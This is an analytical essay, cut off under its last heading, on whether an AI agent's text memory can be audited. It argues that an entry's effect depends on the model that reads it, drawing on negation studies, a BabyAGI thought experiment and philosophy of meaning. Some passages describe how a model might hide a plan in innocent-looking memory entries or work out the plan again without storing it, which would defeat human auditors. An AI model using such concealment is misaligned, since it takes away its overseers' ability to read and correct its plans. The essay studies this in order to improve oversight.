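# Why the meaning of an AI agent's stored memory depends on the model that reads it

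## How an agent's stored memory works and why it is said to be inspectable

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model, and on its context, which is the text it receives. The model itself stores nothing between uses, so a new chat starts with the same weights and none of the text from earlier chats. An AI agent is a language model inside a larger program that calls the model repeatedly, passes its output to tools such as a file editor, and feeds the results back in. An agent that works on something for weeks has to carry information across sessions, so developers usually have it save pieces of text that are put into the model's context later.

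Each piece of information an agent saves is a memory entry. Together the entries form the memory store, which sits in files or a database outside the model's weights. Entries are usually ordinary sentences, so an auditor (anyone who reads the store to judge whether it is acceptable) can read them without special tools. Many people conclude that the memory store can be inspected in a way that the weights cannot.

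### One entry, from a conversation to a later prompt

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces its study of memory in chat assistants with the example "the user is vegetarian". Such an entry might originate when a user asks for help with a shopping list and mentions that she doesn't eat meat. The system turns her remark into a short statement about her and adds it to the store. According to *PersistBench*, ChatGPT may do this at each turn of the conversation, and Claude at the end of the session.

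On Thursday she opens a new session and asks for a dinner recipe. Before her question reaches the model, the software copies the store into the system context, which is background text sent with the user's message. The model receives the line about vegetarianism and the recipe request as one piece of text, so it is much more likely to suggest lentil curry than roast chicken.

This fits in two short formulas. Let M be the memory store, a set of statements m₁, …, mₙ, and let q be the user's new query. The prompt p is the two joined together:

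p = [M ‖ q]

where ‖ means placing one text after the other. The answer y then comes from the model:

y ~ f_θ(· | p)

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, and the tilde means that y is sampled from the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, given p. Everything the assistant carries over from Monday enters through M. The assistant behaves differently on Thursday because its input has changed. The weights θ are the same as they were on Monday, and they are also the same for a different user who eats steak.

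The behavioural effect of an entry m is the difference between what the model does with m in its input and what it does without it, all else equal. In the same notation, this is the difference between f_θ(· | [M ‖ q]) and f_θ(· | [M without m ‖ q]). Both are sets of probabilities, so an entry can have an effect that no single answer reveals. The effect is plain in an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, which shows two answers to a question about buying parts for automatic flash metering underwater. The model gives a general shopping list without memory, but with memory it names the user's Sony camera, its housing and both makes of underwater flash, and recommends one particular trigger. OpenAI chose the pair to show off the feature, so it is weak evidence of how often memory has an effect.

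### What current products load

In the formula, every prompt includes the whole store. Pulipaka and colleagues describe this as the simplest setting and a common one. Agents with larger stores load only part of their stored memory.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes notes for itself as it works. At the start of each session, the program that runs the model loads an index file called MEMORY.md, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. According to Anthropic, longer notes stay in separate files until the model requests one. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which is for developers building their own agents, relies even more on requests from the model. The model outputs a command to view, create or edit a file in a memory directory, and the developer's application carries out the command and returns the result to the model's context.

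OpenClaw, another agent, keeps its memory in plain text files in a workspace folder. One file holds preferences and another holds lasting facts and decisions, and both load when a session starts. OpenClaw has the agent write preferences as directives, so the vegetarian entry might well be stored as "Suggest vegetarian dishes". According to its documentation, the model remembers only what the agent saves to disk, and "there is no hidden state." This is the strongest version of the claim that stored memory is inspectable.

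With all three, a person can open the files in an ordinary editor and change or delete their contents. ChatGPT has partly moved away from this. Its first memory feature, from April 2024, was a list of separate saved items. The 2026 system runs a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, over past chats and keeps a continually updated synthesis. The user reviews a summary of that synthesis. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave things out, including details from sources that it does not display individually. Some users can still switch back to the older list. The usual case for inspectable memory assumes that a person can read M itself, but the summary is only a description of M.

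### Why text looks safer than retraining

A developer could also make an assistant remember that someone is vegetarian by training the model further on her conversations, which would change its weights from θ to θ′. The assistant might then suggest lentil curry without any entry in its prompt. But nobody could find where "vegetarian" is written in θ′, because training spreads its effects over many weights, none of which stands for a fact about her diet.

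Researchers who build memory systems routinely contrast memory stored as text with memory inside the model. *MAPLE* (2026), which proposes an architecture for personalised agents, gives the example of a user called Sarah who prefers code examples to prose explanations. If the agent stores that preference as text, Sarah can see, correct or delete it, and a developer can look up what the agent retrieved when it does something odd. If a developer trains the preference into the model's weights, the agent's knowledge feels more natural in use, but Sarah and the developer lose that transparency. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes text-like memory as typically transparent and easy to edit, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes memory inside the model as often less transparent and harder to edit safely.

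Being able to undo a memory matters as much as being able to read it. If the user starts eating fish, she deletes one line, the next prompt lacks that line, and the model's answers return to what they would have been without it. She may have to delete it in several places, since OpenAI notes that removing a chat does not necessarily remove a memory saved from it. Undoing a piece of training is much harder. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) notes that revising weight updates takes considerable resources, and that the updates can interfere with other things the model has learned and often depend on the particular model. Text can be stored independently of any particular model. OpenClaw can import memory files written by Claude Code and two other agents, but no one could import a patch made for another model's weights in the same way.

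The readability of an agent's memory serves as a reason for rules to treat changes to it more leniently than the agent's changes to its own weights. Both can change what the agent does later, but only memory is thought to leave a record that a person can check.

### The argument from stored sentences

The fullest philosophical case for this view is *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023). It argues that agents built around language models are easier to keep under human control than agents trained by older methods, in large part because their memory is readable.

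In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a set of agents for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a file called the memory stream, which begins with a backstory and grows as the agent observes things. The underlying model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) gives each entry an importance score. When the agent has to act, a retrieval function ranks the entries by a weighted sum of their importance, recency and relevance to the situation, and only the high-ranking entries go into the prompt. The agent also draws general conclusions from its recent entries and makes a plan for the next day, and both are added to the stream. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day trying to persuade people to vote for him. An observer can look in his file to find out why he is doing this.

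A language agent stores its beliefs, desires and plans, or at least something that works like them, as sentences, and the surrounding program gives each sentence its job. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini build their argument on this arrangement. Their paper *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) says more explicitly that a representation's job depends on how the system uses it, above all in planning, so a representation with the content "I am eating" could be a belief or a desire. If the program does enforce these jobs, an observer can learn the agent's goals by reading the sentences filed as goals.

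The language model's network stays opaque, and they do not claim otherwise. They compare the agent with a person, whose neurons are also opaque but whose conduct we explain by citing what the person believes and wants. They expect the same kind of explanation to work for an agent whose beliefs and wants are in a file.

Their overall risk estimate depends heavily on this readability. They start from Joseph Carlsmith's figures for the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, which multiply to roughly 10%. One of those figures, 0.4, is the chance that an AI system's power-seeking, once started, would grow until it permanently disempowered humanity. They argue that plans in natural language are easier to detect and disable, perhaps even automatically, and in their main illustration they lower this figure to 0.04. With their other adjustments, the total falls to about 0.05%, or to 1.9% on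 more modest assumptions. They offer these numbers only to make the argument concrete, and it would be a mistake to rely on them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider a model with aims of its own. They imagine a future model, "GPT-10", inside an agent whose job is to organise a Valentine's Day party. The model might write a party plan that secretly served some other purpose. They answer, first, that nobody tells the model that its outputs steer an agent, and it has no information about how the agent works, so it has neither a motive to mislead nor any idea which answers would help. Second, the model's weights do not change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by storing information about it in the agent's memory, where that information "would not be secret."

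The first part no longer holds. When a developer turns on the memory tool for Claude, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to the prompt that tells the model to check its memory directory before anything else, to record its progress there, and to assume that its context may disappear at any moment. The model has therefore been told explicitly that what it writes now will guide its later work. This removes one of the two reasons for thinking that a model couldn't hide plans in its notes, though it isn't evidence that any model does.

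The second part is better supported, since the products described above also don't change θ while the agent runs. But "would not be secret" also assumes that a person reading the stored plan would recognise it as that plan. If the model can write an innocent-looking sentence and later act on it in some other way, a person could read the sentence without discovering the plan. The dispute over translation functions, rules that map a stored sentence to what it means for the agent that uses it, is about this assumption.

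### A record and a forecast

Auditors may want to know what an agent saved to its memory store, when it saved it, and whether it is still there. They may also want to use the store to predict what the agent will do, which is a quite different task.

Reading an agent's stored memory is nearly enough to find out what it records. A user who wants to know whether her assistant saved a remark about her health can look through the stored text. Some systems complicate this. For example, ChatGPT's summary is partial, and OpenClaw keeps an overlong memory file whole on disk but loads only a shortened copy, so an auditor may read lines the model never receives. Better tools can fix most of these problems. *MAPLE* calls text transparent in the sense that a person can see exactly what the agent has stored.

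Forecasting y is harder because y depends on the next query and on θ as well as on the record, M. In Smallville, θ also helps determine which entries reach the prompt, because the model scores them. A text-only inspection, whose verdict depends on the stored words and not on which model reads them, does not account for θ.

The companies behind these products don't promise that stored memory will predict what an agent does either. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the model treats memory as "context, not enforced configuration", and that anyone who needs to be certain an action is blocked should use a separate mechanism. OpenClaw gives similar advice about approvals and sandboxing. OpenAI says that the sources it lists under a personalised answer may not include every factor that shaped it. Claude Code also has a command that checks a user's instruction files for problems, including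 instructions written for older models, so Anthropic evidently expects that wording suited to one model may not suit a later one.

The forecast is easy in the vegetarian case, even though the entry doesn't mention chicken. The model gets from "vegetarian" to a recipe without chicken through a learned association, a link between text and behaviour that training has put into the weights. The auditor makes the same step from her own knowledge of the word, and her forecast is right because the two agree. Such a forecast could fail in two ways. The reading model, meaning the specific model version that receives the entry and acts on it, might do something that no human reader would expect from the text. This is a human–model difference, and it could be the same for every model. Or two models might act differently on the same entry in the same setting, which is a model–model difference. Only a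 model–model difference would mean that an auditor has to know which model will read the store before she can predict its effect.

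## A task list stored as its opposite: the argument and the first reply

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also posted their essay on LessWrong, an online forum. One commenter objected to a sentence claiming that a language agent's architecture enforces the roles of its stored beliefs and desires. The commenter thought this couldn't be true of every possible language agent, and gave a counterexample based on BabyAGI, a real program.

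Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI in March 2023. It works through a list of tasks, called the task queue, in a loop. According to AgentWiki, the original version has a language model carry out the first task in the queue, with the results of earlier tasks as context. The model then writes new tasks based on the result and the overall objective, and the program sorts the queue by priority and starts again. Fortune (2023) reported that BabyAGI became popular partly because its code was simpler than that of Auto-GPT, a similar agent.

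An auditor who wants to know what BabyAGI will do next would open the queue. The commenter imagines wrapping the queue in a small function that saves the opposite of every task and reverses it again on retrieval. If the loop produces the task "Write a poem about existential risk", the wrapper saves "Do not write a poem about existential risk". When the loop retrieves its next task, the wrapper restores the original and passes it to the model, which writes the poem. The auditor, reading the saved task as plain English, would conclude that the agent plans not to write it.

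The commenter called the example pathological and agreed that stored English will usually mean what it appears to mean, but objected to treating this as guaranteed.

### The translation-function reply

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that they never meant that every architecture gives stored text the same role. They claim that for any particular language agent "there is a translation function recoverable from its architecture", and that this is enough to make the agent interpretable. In their example, a stored "Do not write a poem" in the reversed queue amounts to a plan not to not write a poem, which is a plan to write one.

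Let N be the operation that turns a task into its opposite, so that N(N(T)) = T for any task T. The wrapped agent stores the sentence s = N(T), and the auditor recovers the task by applying N to s. The translation function for this agent is therefore τ(s) = N(s). For ordinary BabyAGI it is τ(s) = s, so the auditor can read the stored sentence literally.

The reply works for this example. The wrapper is a few lines of code, and anyone who reads them knows which τ to use. The auditor could even skip the code and log what the model receives, because the wrapper undoes the reversal in the stored copy before the prompt reaches the model.

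The reply implies that two agents could have word-for-word identical queues and opposite plans, so someone who inspected only the text would have to be wrong about one of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that an auditor has to know the architecture to interpret the text. This is a small concession if the architecture is a short program that anyone can read.

### The same reversal in the weights

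Without the wrapper, two copies of ordinary BabyAGI could have the same program code and the same stored line, "Do not write a poem about existential risk", which the code copies into the prompt unchanged. One copy could run on a model that doesn't write the poem, and the other on a model that picked up a habit in training of carrying out whatever task a prohibition mentions.

A translation function recovered from the code can use only the code and the stored sentence. Both are the same in the two agents, so the function must give the same translation for each. But one agent writes a poem and the other doesn't, so the translation is wrong for one of them. Reading the code more carefully won't help, because the difference is a learned association in one model's weights.

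Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the weights are part of the architecture too. A translation function would then certainly exist, because the weights and the input together fix the probability of every output. But their reply works only if an auditor can recover that function, and they agree that the network is opaque. With current methods, the practical way to find out what a sentence does to a model is usually a behavioural test, in which the model is run on the sentence and the result applies only to that model.

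Other comments in the thread suggest how an agent's behaviour might stop matching its stored text without anyone planning it. One commenter expects that training agents by reward on tasks will push them away from ordinary English, because English is an inefficient code for their purposes. Another responds to the claim that a scheming model would have to keep its plan in the agent's memory. The commenter says the model might not need to store the plan, because if some ordinary-looking context leads it to a plan once, similar context will probably lead it to work out the same plan again. The memory would then contain no coded message for an auditor to find. Both commenters are speculating about more capable models, and neither gives an example of a model doing these things.

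### Models that mishandle "not"

The simpler failure in the poem example has better evidence. Earlier work had found that language models tend to ignore a "not" added to an instruction. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) tested models on such instructions and found that making them larger was an inefficient remedy, and that models trained to follow instructions did only somewhat better. Such a model treats "Do not write a poem" roughly as a request for a poem, as in the commenter's reversed queue, but with no wrapper for an auditor to find.

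Models have improved a great deal since 2022, but some still have the problem. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with statements about ethical choices, worded in several ways. It put the answers on a common scale, so disagreeing with "They should NOT rob the store" counted as endorsing the robbery. With the plain wording "should", endorsement rates were similar, at 31% for Chinese commercial models, 25% for American commercial models and 29% for open-source models. With "should NOT", the open-source models' rate rose to 80%, and with a more complicated negated wording to 97%, far above the averages for both commercial groups.

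Most of the effect looks like the open-source models misreading the negated sentence, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they approve of robbery. A model that skipped the word "not" would agree with "They should NOT rob the store" as rarely as it agrees with "They should rob the store", about 29% of the time. If every answer is either agreement or disagreement, the conversion would count the other 71% as endorsements of robbery. The observed 80% isn't far from that, though the 97% figure is harder to explain this way. The reason hardly matters to an auditor, because the groups still respond alike to the plain sentence and very differently to the negated one, which is a model–model difference.

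*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a similar result from an audit by Elkins and Chun, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and every time under compound negation. Both audits concern ethical judgements, so they don't measure how often agents disobey prohibitions in their memory. But they show that a difference of this kind can arise in models that nobody has tampered with.

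### Defining what an entry does

To compare models properly, we need to turn an entry's behavioural effect into a number. As before, m is the entry, q the user's query and θ the model's weights. Let c be everything else in the input, including the other entries. The effect of m is then the change from

p_θ(y | c, q) to p_θ(y | c, m, q)

where y is the output. To get a single number out of these two distributions, the auditor picks a kind of behaviour A that she cares about, such as writing a poem, and takes the difference in its probability:

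e_θ(m) = p_θ(A | c, m, q) − p_θ(A | c, q)

This is the effect rate of m on that model. For example, an agent that produces a pamphlet on existential risk might include a poem in 30% of runs when its memory has no line about poems. Adding the line "Do not write a poem about existential risk" would lower this to 0% on an ordinary model, an effect rate of −0.3. On a model that reverses prohibitions, the same line might raise it to 90%, an effect rate of +0.6.

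The subtraction accounts for differences between models that exist even without the entry. For example, one model may write more poems than another.

Researchers who study how models weigh new information against what they learned in training use measures of the same type. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines a "persuasion score" for how much a piece of context changes a model's probabilities for the possible answers to a question. It computed the score for contexts about 122 kinds of fact, a third of them negated. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025), Nguyen, Du and colleagues add a direction by measuring how far the context moves the model's answers towards a chosen target, such as Tagalog as the official language of Austria. Both scores depend on the model as well as the context.

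A change to a prompt can also affect a model without changing its final answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), most models were nearly perfect on plain prompts, and all did significantly worse on negated ones. Yet adding the negation consistently shifted the probabilities towards the right answer, even in models that still answered wrongly. An auditor who compared only the final answers could conclude that the "not" had no effect.

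A related idea in information theory can look like the same thing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures how much a text X reveals about an outcome Y to a given family of predictors V:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average penalty for bad predictions that any member of V can achieve with X, and H_V(Y) is the smallest without X. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls this measure "observer-relative" and illustrates it with encryption, since decrypting a message increases the information a reader can use. By this measure, the same text can contain different amounts of usable information for two readers.

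However, usable information measures how well the best model in a family could use a text, while an auditor needs to know what one particular model will do. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems whose input offers the same one bit of usable information, though one never makes an error and the other is wrong half the time. The definition above therefore specifies a particular θ.

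### What a forecast from the text must miss

Suppose the entry m has effect rate a on one model and b on another, in the same context and with the same query. An auditor who sees only the text gives a single forecast, x. She misses the first model by |x − a| and the second by |x − b|. Whatever x is, the two misses together are at least as large as the distance between a and b:

|x − a| + |x − b| ≥ |a − b|

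For any text-only forecast, the errors on the two models add up to at least |a − b|, so at least one error is |a − b|/2 or more.

In the poem example, a is −0.3 and b is +0.6. The gap is 0.9, so any single forecast must be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of the models. The auditor can limit her worst error to 0.45 by forecasting the midpoint, +0.15, but that is accurate for neither model. The mean of her two errors is also at least 0.45. A range would have to be at least 0.9 wide to include both values. If she only has to pass or fail the entry, and her rule is to fail anything that makes poems more likely, she should pass it for one model and fail it for the other.

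The calculation works for any number of models, with a and b as the lowest and highest effect rates among them. It doesn't depend on the auditor's skill or how long she spends with the file.

This argument doesn't establish how large the gap is for the entries that agents actually store. If a and b are equal, the bound is zero, and reading could be a good way to forecast. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same user profiles to eighteen models, and their measurements are a better guide to the size of the gap than an invented example about poems.

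The bound also separates two claims that are easy to run together. Let h be the effect that a human reader would expect from the text. A human–model difference is a gap between h and a model's actual effect rate, and a model–model difference is a gap between a and b. The poem entry could turn out in any of these ways:

| Situation | Human forecast (h) | Model 1 (a) | Model 2 (b) | Can one forecast from the text be right for both? |
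|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models obey the entry | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | Yes |
| Both models reverse it | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | Yes, once the auditor learns about the reversal |
| Only Model 2 reverses it | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 | No, it misses one by at least 0.45 |

When both models reverse the entry, the auditor's first guess is badly wrong, but she can correct it permanently. She learns that models do the opposite of what prohibitions say and reads every store accordingly, so her verdicts still depend only on the stored words.

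*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) kept the target and the automatic checker the same and varied only whether an instruction ruled something out by direct negation, complex negation, avoidance or exclusion. Patterns of compliance differed between the wordings, although a person would probably treat "do not use" and "avoid using" as the same request. This problem might be correctable. If every model responded to the wordings in the same way, an auditor could keep a list of the weak ones and read without asking which model was in use. The list would be unreliable if only some models responded that way.

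A human forecast made from the text is a text-only forecast, so the bound applies to it. When two models differ by some amount, the human reader is wrong about at least one of them by at least half that amount. The reverse does not hold, because a human reader can be wrong about every model even when the models don't differ.

### Two objections

One might reply that a competent auditor would never forecast from the text alone, but would ask which model was going to read the store and adjust for it. She should, and the bound doesn't apply to her, because her forecast now depends on θ as well as m. But the reply concedes that the words alone are not enough, which was the point in dispute. It also means that when a developer switches the agent to a newer model, the auditor has to check whether her old forecasts still hold, even though nothing in the file has changed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini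 can keep their translation function, but it becomes a separate function τ_θ for each model, and the auditor has to establish each one by testing.

The other objection is that the argument proves too much, because the meaning of a note between people also depends on who reads it. If a manager writes "Sort out the Henderson account", one employee might issue a refund and another might send a final demand. The bound applies to these two employees exactly as it applies to two models, yet we don't conclude that nobody can inspect an office's paperwork. If the argument implied that, we would have a reason to reject it.

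The bound does apply to people, but its consequences depend on the size of the gap, and we have good reason to think the gap is small for most notes between colleagues. The person checking the paperwork speaks the same language as the employees and has probably done similar work, so her own reaction to a note is decent evidence of theirs. Where readers differ a lot, we already specify the reader. For example, a hospital lets doctors write drug charts in abbreviations because trained staff will read them. Inspecting human notes has always involved assumptions about who reads them, and long experience supports those assumptions.

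An auditor of an agent's memory has less evidence to work with. She isn't a language model, so her own reaction to a sentence is good evidence only to the extent that models respond to text as people do. A developer can also replace the reading model by changing one setting, much faster than an office replaces all its staff.

### Could the translation be simple?

One contributor to the thread defends the translation-function reply on this ground, suggesting that the function may be simple in terms of ordinary human meanings, given what researchers already know about language models. If so, the auditor will usually be right to read the words as English.

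As evidence, the comment links to a discussion under another forum post, *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, which argues that a system can predict human text well without working anything like a human mind. A commenter there disagrees and lists more than a dozen papers comparing language models with recordings of brain activity. In many of these, researchers find that a model's internal activity while processing a passage helps to predict the brain activity of people who hear or read it. The commenter relies on the accumulated results from different methods and laboratories and doesn't treat any one paper as decisive.

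Others in the discussion have doubts. One had looked at one or two such papers and found them very weak, though he couldn't find them again. The post's author accepts that models may resemble the parts of the brain that process language, but denies that this makes them similar to human cognition as a whole, and adds that similar structure doesn't imply similar function. The list itself includes a paper that offers a different explanation of why language models fit brain data.

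The suggestion deserves more weight than these papers alone would justify, because millions of people give models instructions in ordinary English every day, and the models mostly do something recognisable as what was asked. That could hardly happen if the usual translation were complicated. Two models that both stay close to the human reading also can't be far from each other, since |a − b| is at most |a − h| + |h − b| in the notation above.

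Brain comparisons, though, concern how a model represents a sentence, while the auditor wants to know what the model does after reading it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) distinguishes understanding a prohibition from complying with it, and reports models that partly suppress a forbidden word, which shows that the instruction registered, but sometimes produce the word anyway. So even if such a model's representation of "Do not say X" closely matched a human brain's, the model might still say X.

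A translation can also be simple without being the same for every model. The reversed task queue has about the simplest translation function imaginable after plain English, "add a not", but an auditor who doesn't know that it applies gets every plan backwards. Skipping the word "not" is just as easy to describe. If some models skip it and others don't, the auditor has two simple translations to choose between, and she can't tell from the stored text which one to use.

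Researchers could test the suggestion directly on memory stores. They could take entries from real agents, ask people who see only the text to predict what each one will do, and then measure how often each entry has an effect on several models, including some released after the predictions. If the predictions held across models, or if a short list of rules could correct the errors for all of them, the translation would be simple in the sense that helps an auditor. Large differences between models on entries that look unremarkable would be strong evidence against the suggestion. A random sample could easily miss such cases, since most entries are probably as harmless as the one about the vegetarian. The researchers would also have to search for exceptions deliberately and include models trained to respond oddly to particular words.

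## Otto's notebook: what a text means and what it does for its reader

Defenders of translation functions claim that such a function gives the meaning of a stored sentence for a particular agent. The evidence for the function is how the agent behaves, but two readers can both understand a sentence and still behave differently after reading it. So an argument that shows what entries do to models may not also show what the entries mean. A well-known thought experiment about a notebook helps separate the two.

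### Otto and the people who find his notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. On their view, information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and it can play that role whether it is stored in a notebook or in a brain.

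Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto a clear case. When the notebook is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it. He can easily access its contents, he automatically endorses what he reads there, and he consciously endorsed it in the past, which is why he wrote it down. They are less sure that a belief requires this past endorsement. All four features concern how Otto treats the notebook. If he stopped trusting it, its entries would no longer be his beliefs, even though the text hadn't changed.

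Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin in but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. The two Ottos have different text but are the same kind of reader. The argument about agent memory depends on the opposite case, in which different readers use the same notebook.

Suppose Otto leaves his notebook on a bench and three people read the line about the museum. A tourist walks to 53rd Street in Manhattan, as Otto would. A man from Brooklyn sets off for the 53rd Street there instead. A woman who saw a fatal crash on the Manhattan street last year knows where the museum is but stays away.

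The man from Brooklyn understands the entry differently from Otto and would point to the wrong place on a map. The woman understands it as Otto does and would point to the right place, but she acts differently because of something else she associates with the street. An observer who only checked who turned up at the museum couldn't tell her from the man.

Models could differ in the same two ways over the entry "the user is vegetarian". One model might suggest salmon because it interprets "vegetarian" as including people who eat fish. Another might answer every question about vegetarians correctly and still suggest salmon, because its training happened to link the word with a salmon recipe. Adding "and doesn't eat fish" to the entry should help the first model but may do nothing for the second. An auditor can get some idea of which problem a model has by asking it what the entry rules out.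 The answers aren't conclusive, because they are only more behaviour, and a model may link the word to the right answers when it is questioned and to the wrong recipes when it suggests meals.

### If the language community fixes the meaning

On one common view, Otto's entry means the same thing whoever reads it, because a sentence gets its meaning from the practices of the people who speak the language, and a single reader can't change it by reacting oddly. In the best-known example, which the philosopher Tyler Burge gave in 1979, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh until his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints. According to Burge, the man had a false belief about arthritis all along, because his community settles what the word means, even though he used it more widely than other people do.

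By the same reasoning, "vegetarian" in a memory file means what English speakers mean by it. A model that suggests salmon has misread or disregarded the entry, and a developer can call this a mistake without investigating how the model processes the word. This supports the view, because developers often need to say that a model has got an instruction wrong.

A word can even have different meanings for two readers who are exactly alike, if they belong to different communities. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, imagines twins who grow up in separate communities. "Grug" means beer in one and whiskey in the other, but at age ten the twins know too little about drink for the difference to have affected them. If each twin had a note that read "Dad likes grug", they would use their notes in the same way, yet one note would be about beer and the other about whiskey. So on the public-language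 view, meaning can vary while use stays the same, and vice versa.

Anyone who holds this view should reject the statement that an entry means different things to different models, or treat it as a loose way of saying that the models do different things with it. But the view doesn't make it easier to predict what a model will do with an entry. An auditor may know what a sentence means in English and still not know whether the model will suggest lentils or salmon.

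### Content that depends on the consumer

Ruth Millikan's paper *Biosemantics* (1989) explains a representation's content by looking at the system that uses it. Her theory is teleological, which means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, that what something represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A system's function is usually whatever it did in the past that led selection to favour it.

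Withrington explains how Millikan's version works in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*. A producer makes the representation and a consumer acts on it. In the past, the consumer's action did some good only under certain conditions, and those conditions are the content. For example, vervet monkeys run into the trees when they hear one kind of alarm call. This protects them from leopards but exposes them to eagles, so the call represents a leopard or something like it. The account also explains how a representation can be wrong. A frog that snaps at a decoy has misrepresented it, because snapping benefited frogs in the past only when something edible was in front of them.

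Millikan applies her theory to human language too, so we can apply it to notebooks. On her theory, an entry's content doesn't change with each new reader. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* explains that the producer and the consumer in her framework have evolved together. Otto writes his notes for himself, and he keeps writing them because they get him where he wants to go. The man from Brooklyn played no part in that history, so his trip to the wrong street doesn't change what the entry represents. Similarly, if a model reacts strangely to an ordinary English word in a memory file, Millikan can say that the model has misused a word whose function comes from its long history among English speakers.

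Millikan's theory would give a different answer for an agent that had developed its own use for a word. Suppose a developer trains an agent with rewards over many sessions in which it writes notes and later reads them. By chance, it starts to write "the user is vegetarian" about people who like short answers, and it keeps its answers short when it reads the line. Those users give it good ratings, so training strengthens both habits. The line now helps the agent only when the user likes short answers, so on the theory it represents that preference for this agent, while for a model without this history it is still about diet.

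The example assumes that training is the right kind of selection. That's plausible because, as Withrington notes, philosophers often extend such theories to learning and cultural inheritance. The drift away from ordinary English that one LessWrong commenter expected would be a case of this kind.

Karen Neander and Paul Pietroski argued against Millikan that benefit alone can assign an animal's perceptions a content that doesn't match what the animal can perceive. Withrington extends their objection to animal signals and proposes that what a signal represents must also be among the causes that prompt the sender to produce it. The proposal doesn't cover human language or software, but if something similar held for agent memory, an entry's content would depend partly on what led the agent to save it, which a later change of reading model couldn't alter.

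### Content that depends on the role

Conceptual role semantics ties meaning more closely to the individual reader. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, defines it as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in the agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. That role includes the effects the representation would have in other circumstances as well as its actual effects. The theory is most convincing for logical words. A person who understands "and" will infer p from "p and q", and will infer "p and q" from p together with q. It's hard to see what more there is to understanding the word.

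Negation is therefore a good place to look for a real difference in meaning between models. Suppose a model always ignores "not". It draws the same conclusions from "Do not write a poem" as from "Write a poem", and if you ask what the user wants, it answers "a poem". On a role theory, the entry doesn't mean to this model what it means to us. A model that correctly reports the prohibition and then writes the poem anyway is harder to classify. Its inferences are normal, but Block's definition also includes decision-making, and the entry's role there has changed.

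Some effects don't count towards meaning even on a role theory. Block's example is that happy thoughts may strengthen a person's immune system, but this effect isn't part of what the thoughts mean. Similarly, a very long memory entry takes up space in the model's context whatever it is about, and the model may do worse as a result. So an auditor who finds that an entry affects two models differently hasn't yet found a difference in meaning.

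It is less clear whether learned associations should count toward meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, all versions of the theory explain meaning by what someone does with an item, not by what accompanies it or is associated with it. The link between "vegetarian" and a salmon recipe is an association, but it also changes what the model does with the word.

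### The holism objection

A role theorist has to decide how much of the role counts towards meaning. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, argue that once part of it counts, it's hard to avoid counting all of it. They start with a broad sense of "inference" that covers any disposition to have one belief cause another, including mere association. If all of these dispositions count, people whose beliefs differ at all will differ in the meaning of everything they believe. No two people would share a belief, and translation would be impossible. Nobody could change her mind either, since the sentence she now rejected would no longer mean what it did when she accepted it.

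Any two language models probably differ at least slightly in what they associate with almost every word. If every association counted as part of a word's meaning, "the user is vegetarian" would mean something different to each model, even if both always suggested the same meals. Its meaning would also change whenever a developer retrained the model, however harmless the training was. An entry's meaning would then depend on its reader, but this wouldn't help an auditor tell dangerous entries from harmless ones, because it would be true of both.

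Some philosophers are willing to accept holism. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, a paper on how a computer could understand language, Rapaport takes an expression's meaning to be its role in the complete system of expressions.

Fodor and Lepore put more weight on another argument, about how words combine. The meaning of a phrase depends on its grammar and the meanings of its words, which is how people can understand new phrases. Inferential roles don't combine in this way. To put invented numbers on their example, suppose a farmer knows of 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, and ten of the cows are brown. Nine of those ten are dangerous, and nothing else is. He should then think that 0.9% of cows and 0.9% of brown things are dangerous, but 90% of brown cows are. "Brown cow" alarms him, and you couldn't work this out from how he reacts to "brown" and to "cow".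 Fodor and Lepore conclude that a word's meaning can't be its whole inferential role.

The cow example also shows why an auditor who lists a model's reaction to each word in its vocabulary could miss abnormal behavior. The model could respond normally to every word in an entry and abnormally to the combination.

### Similar roles and privileged roles

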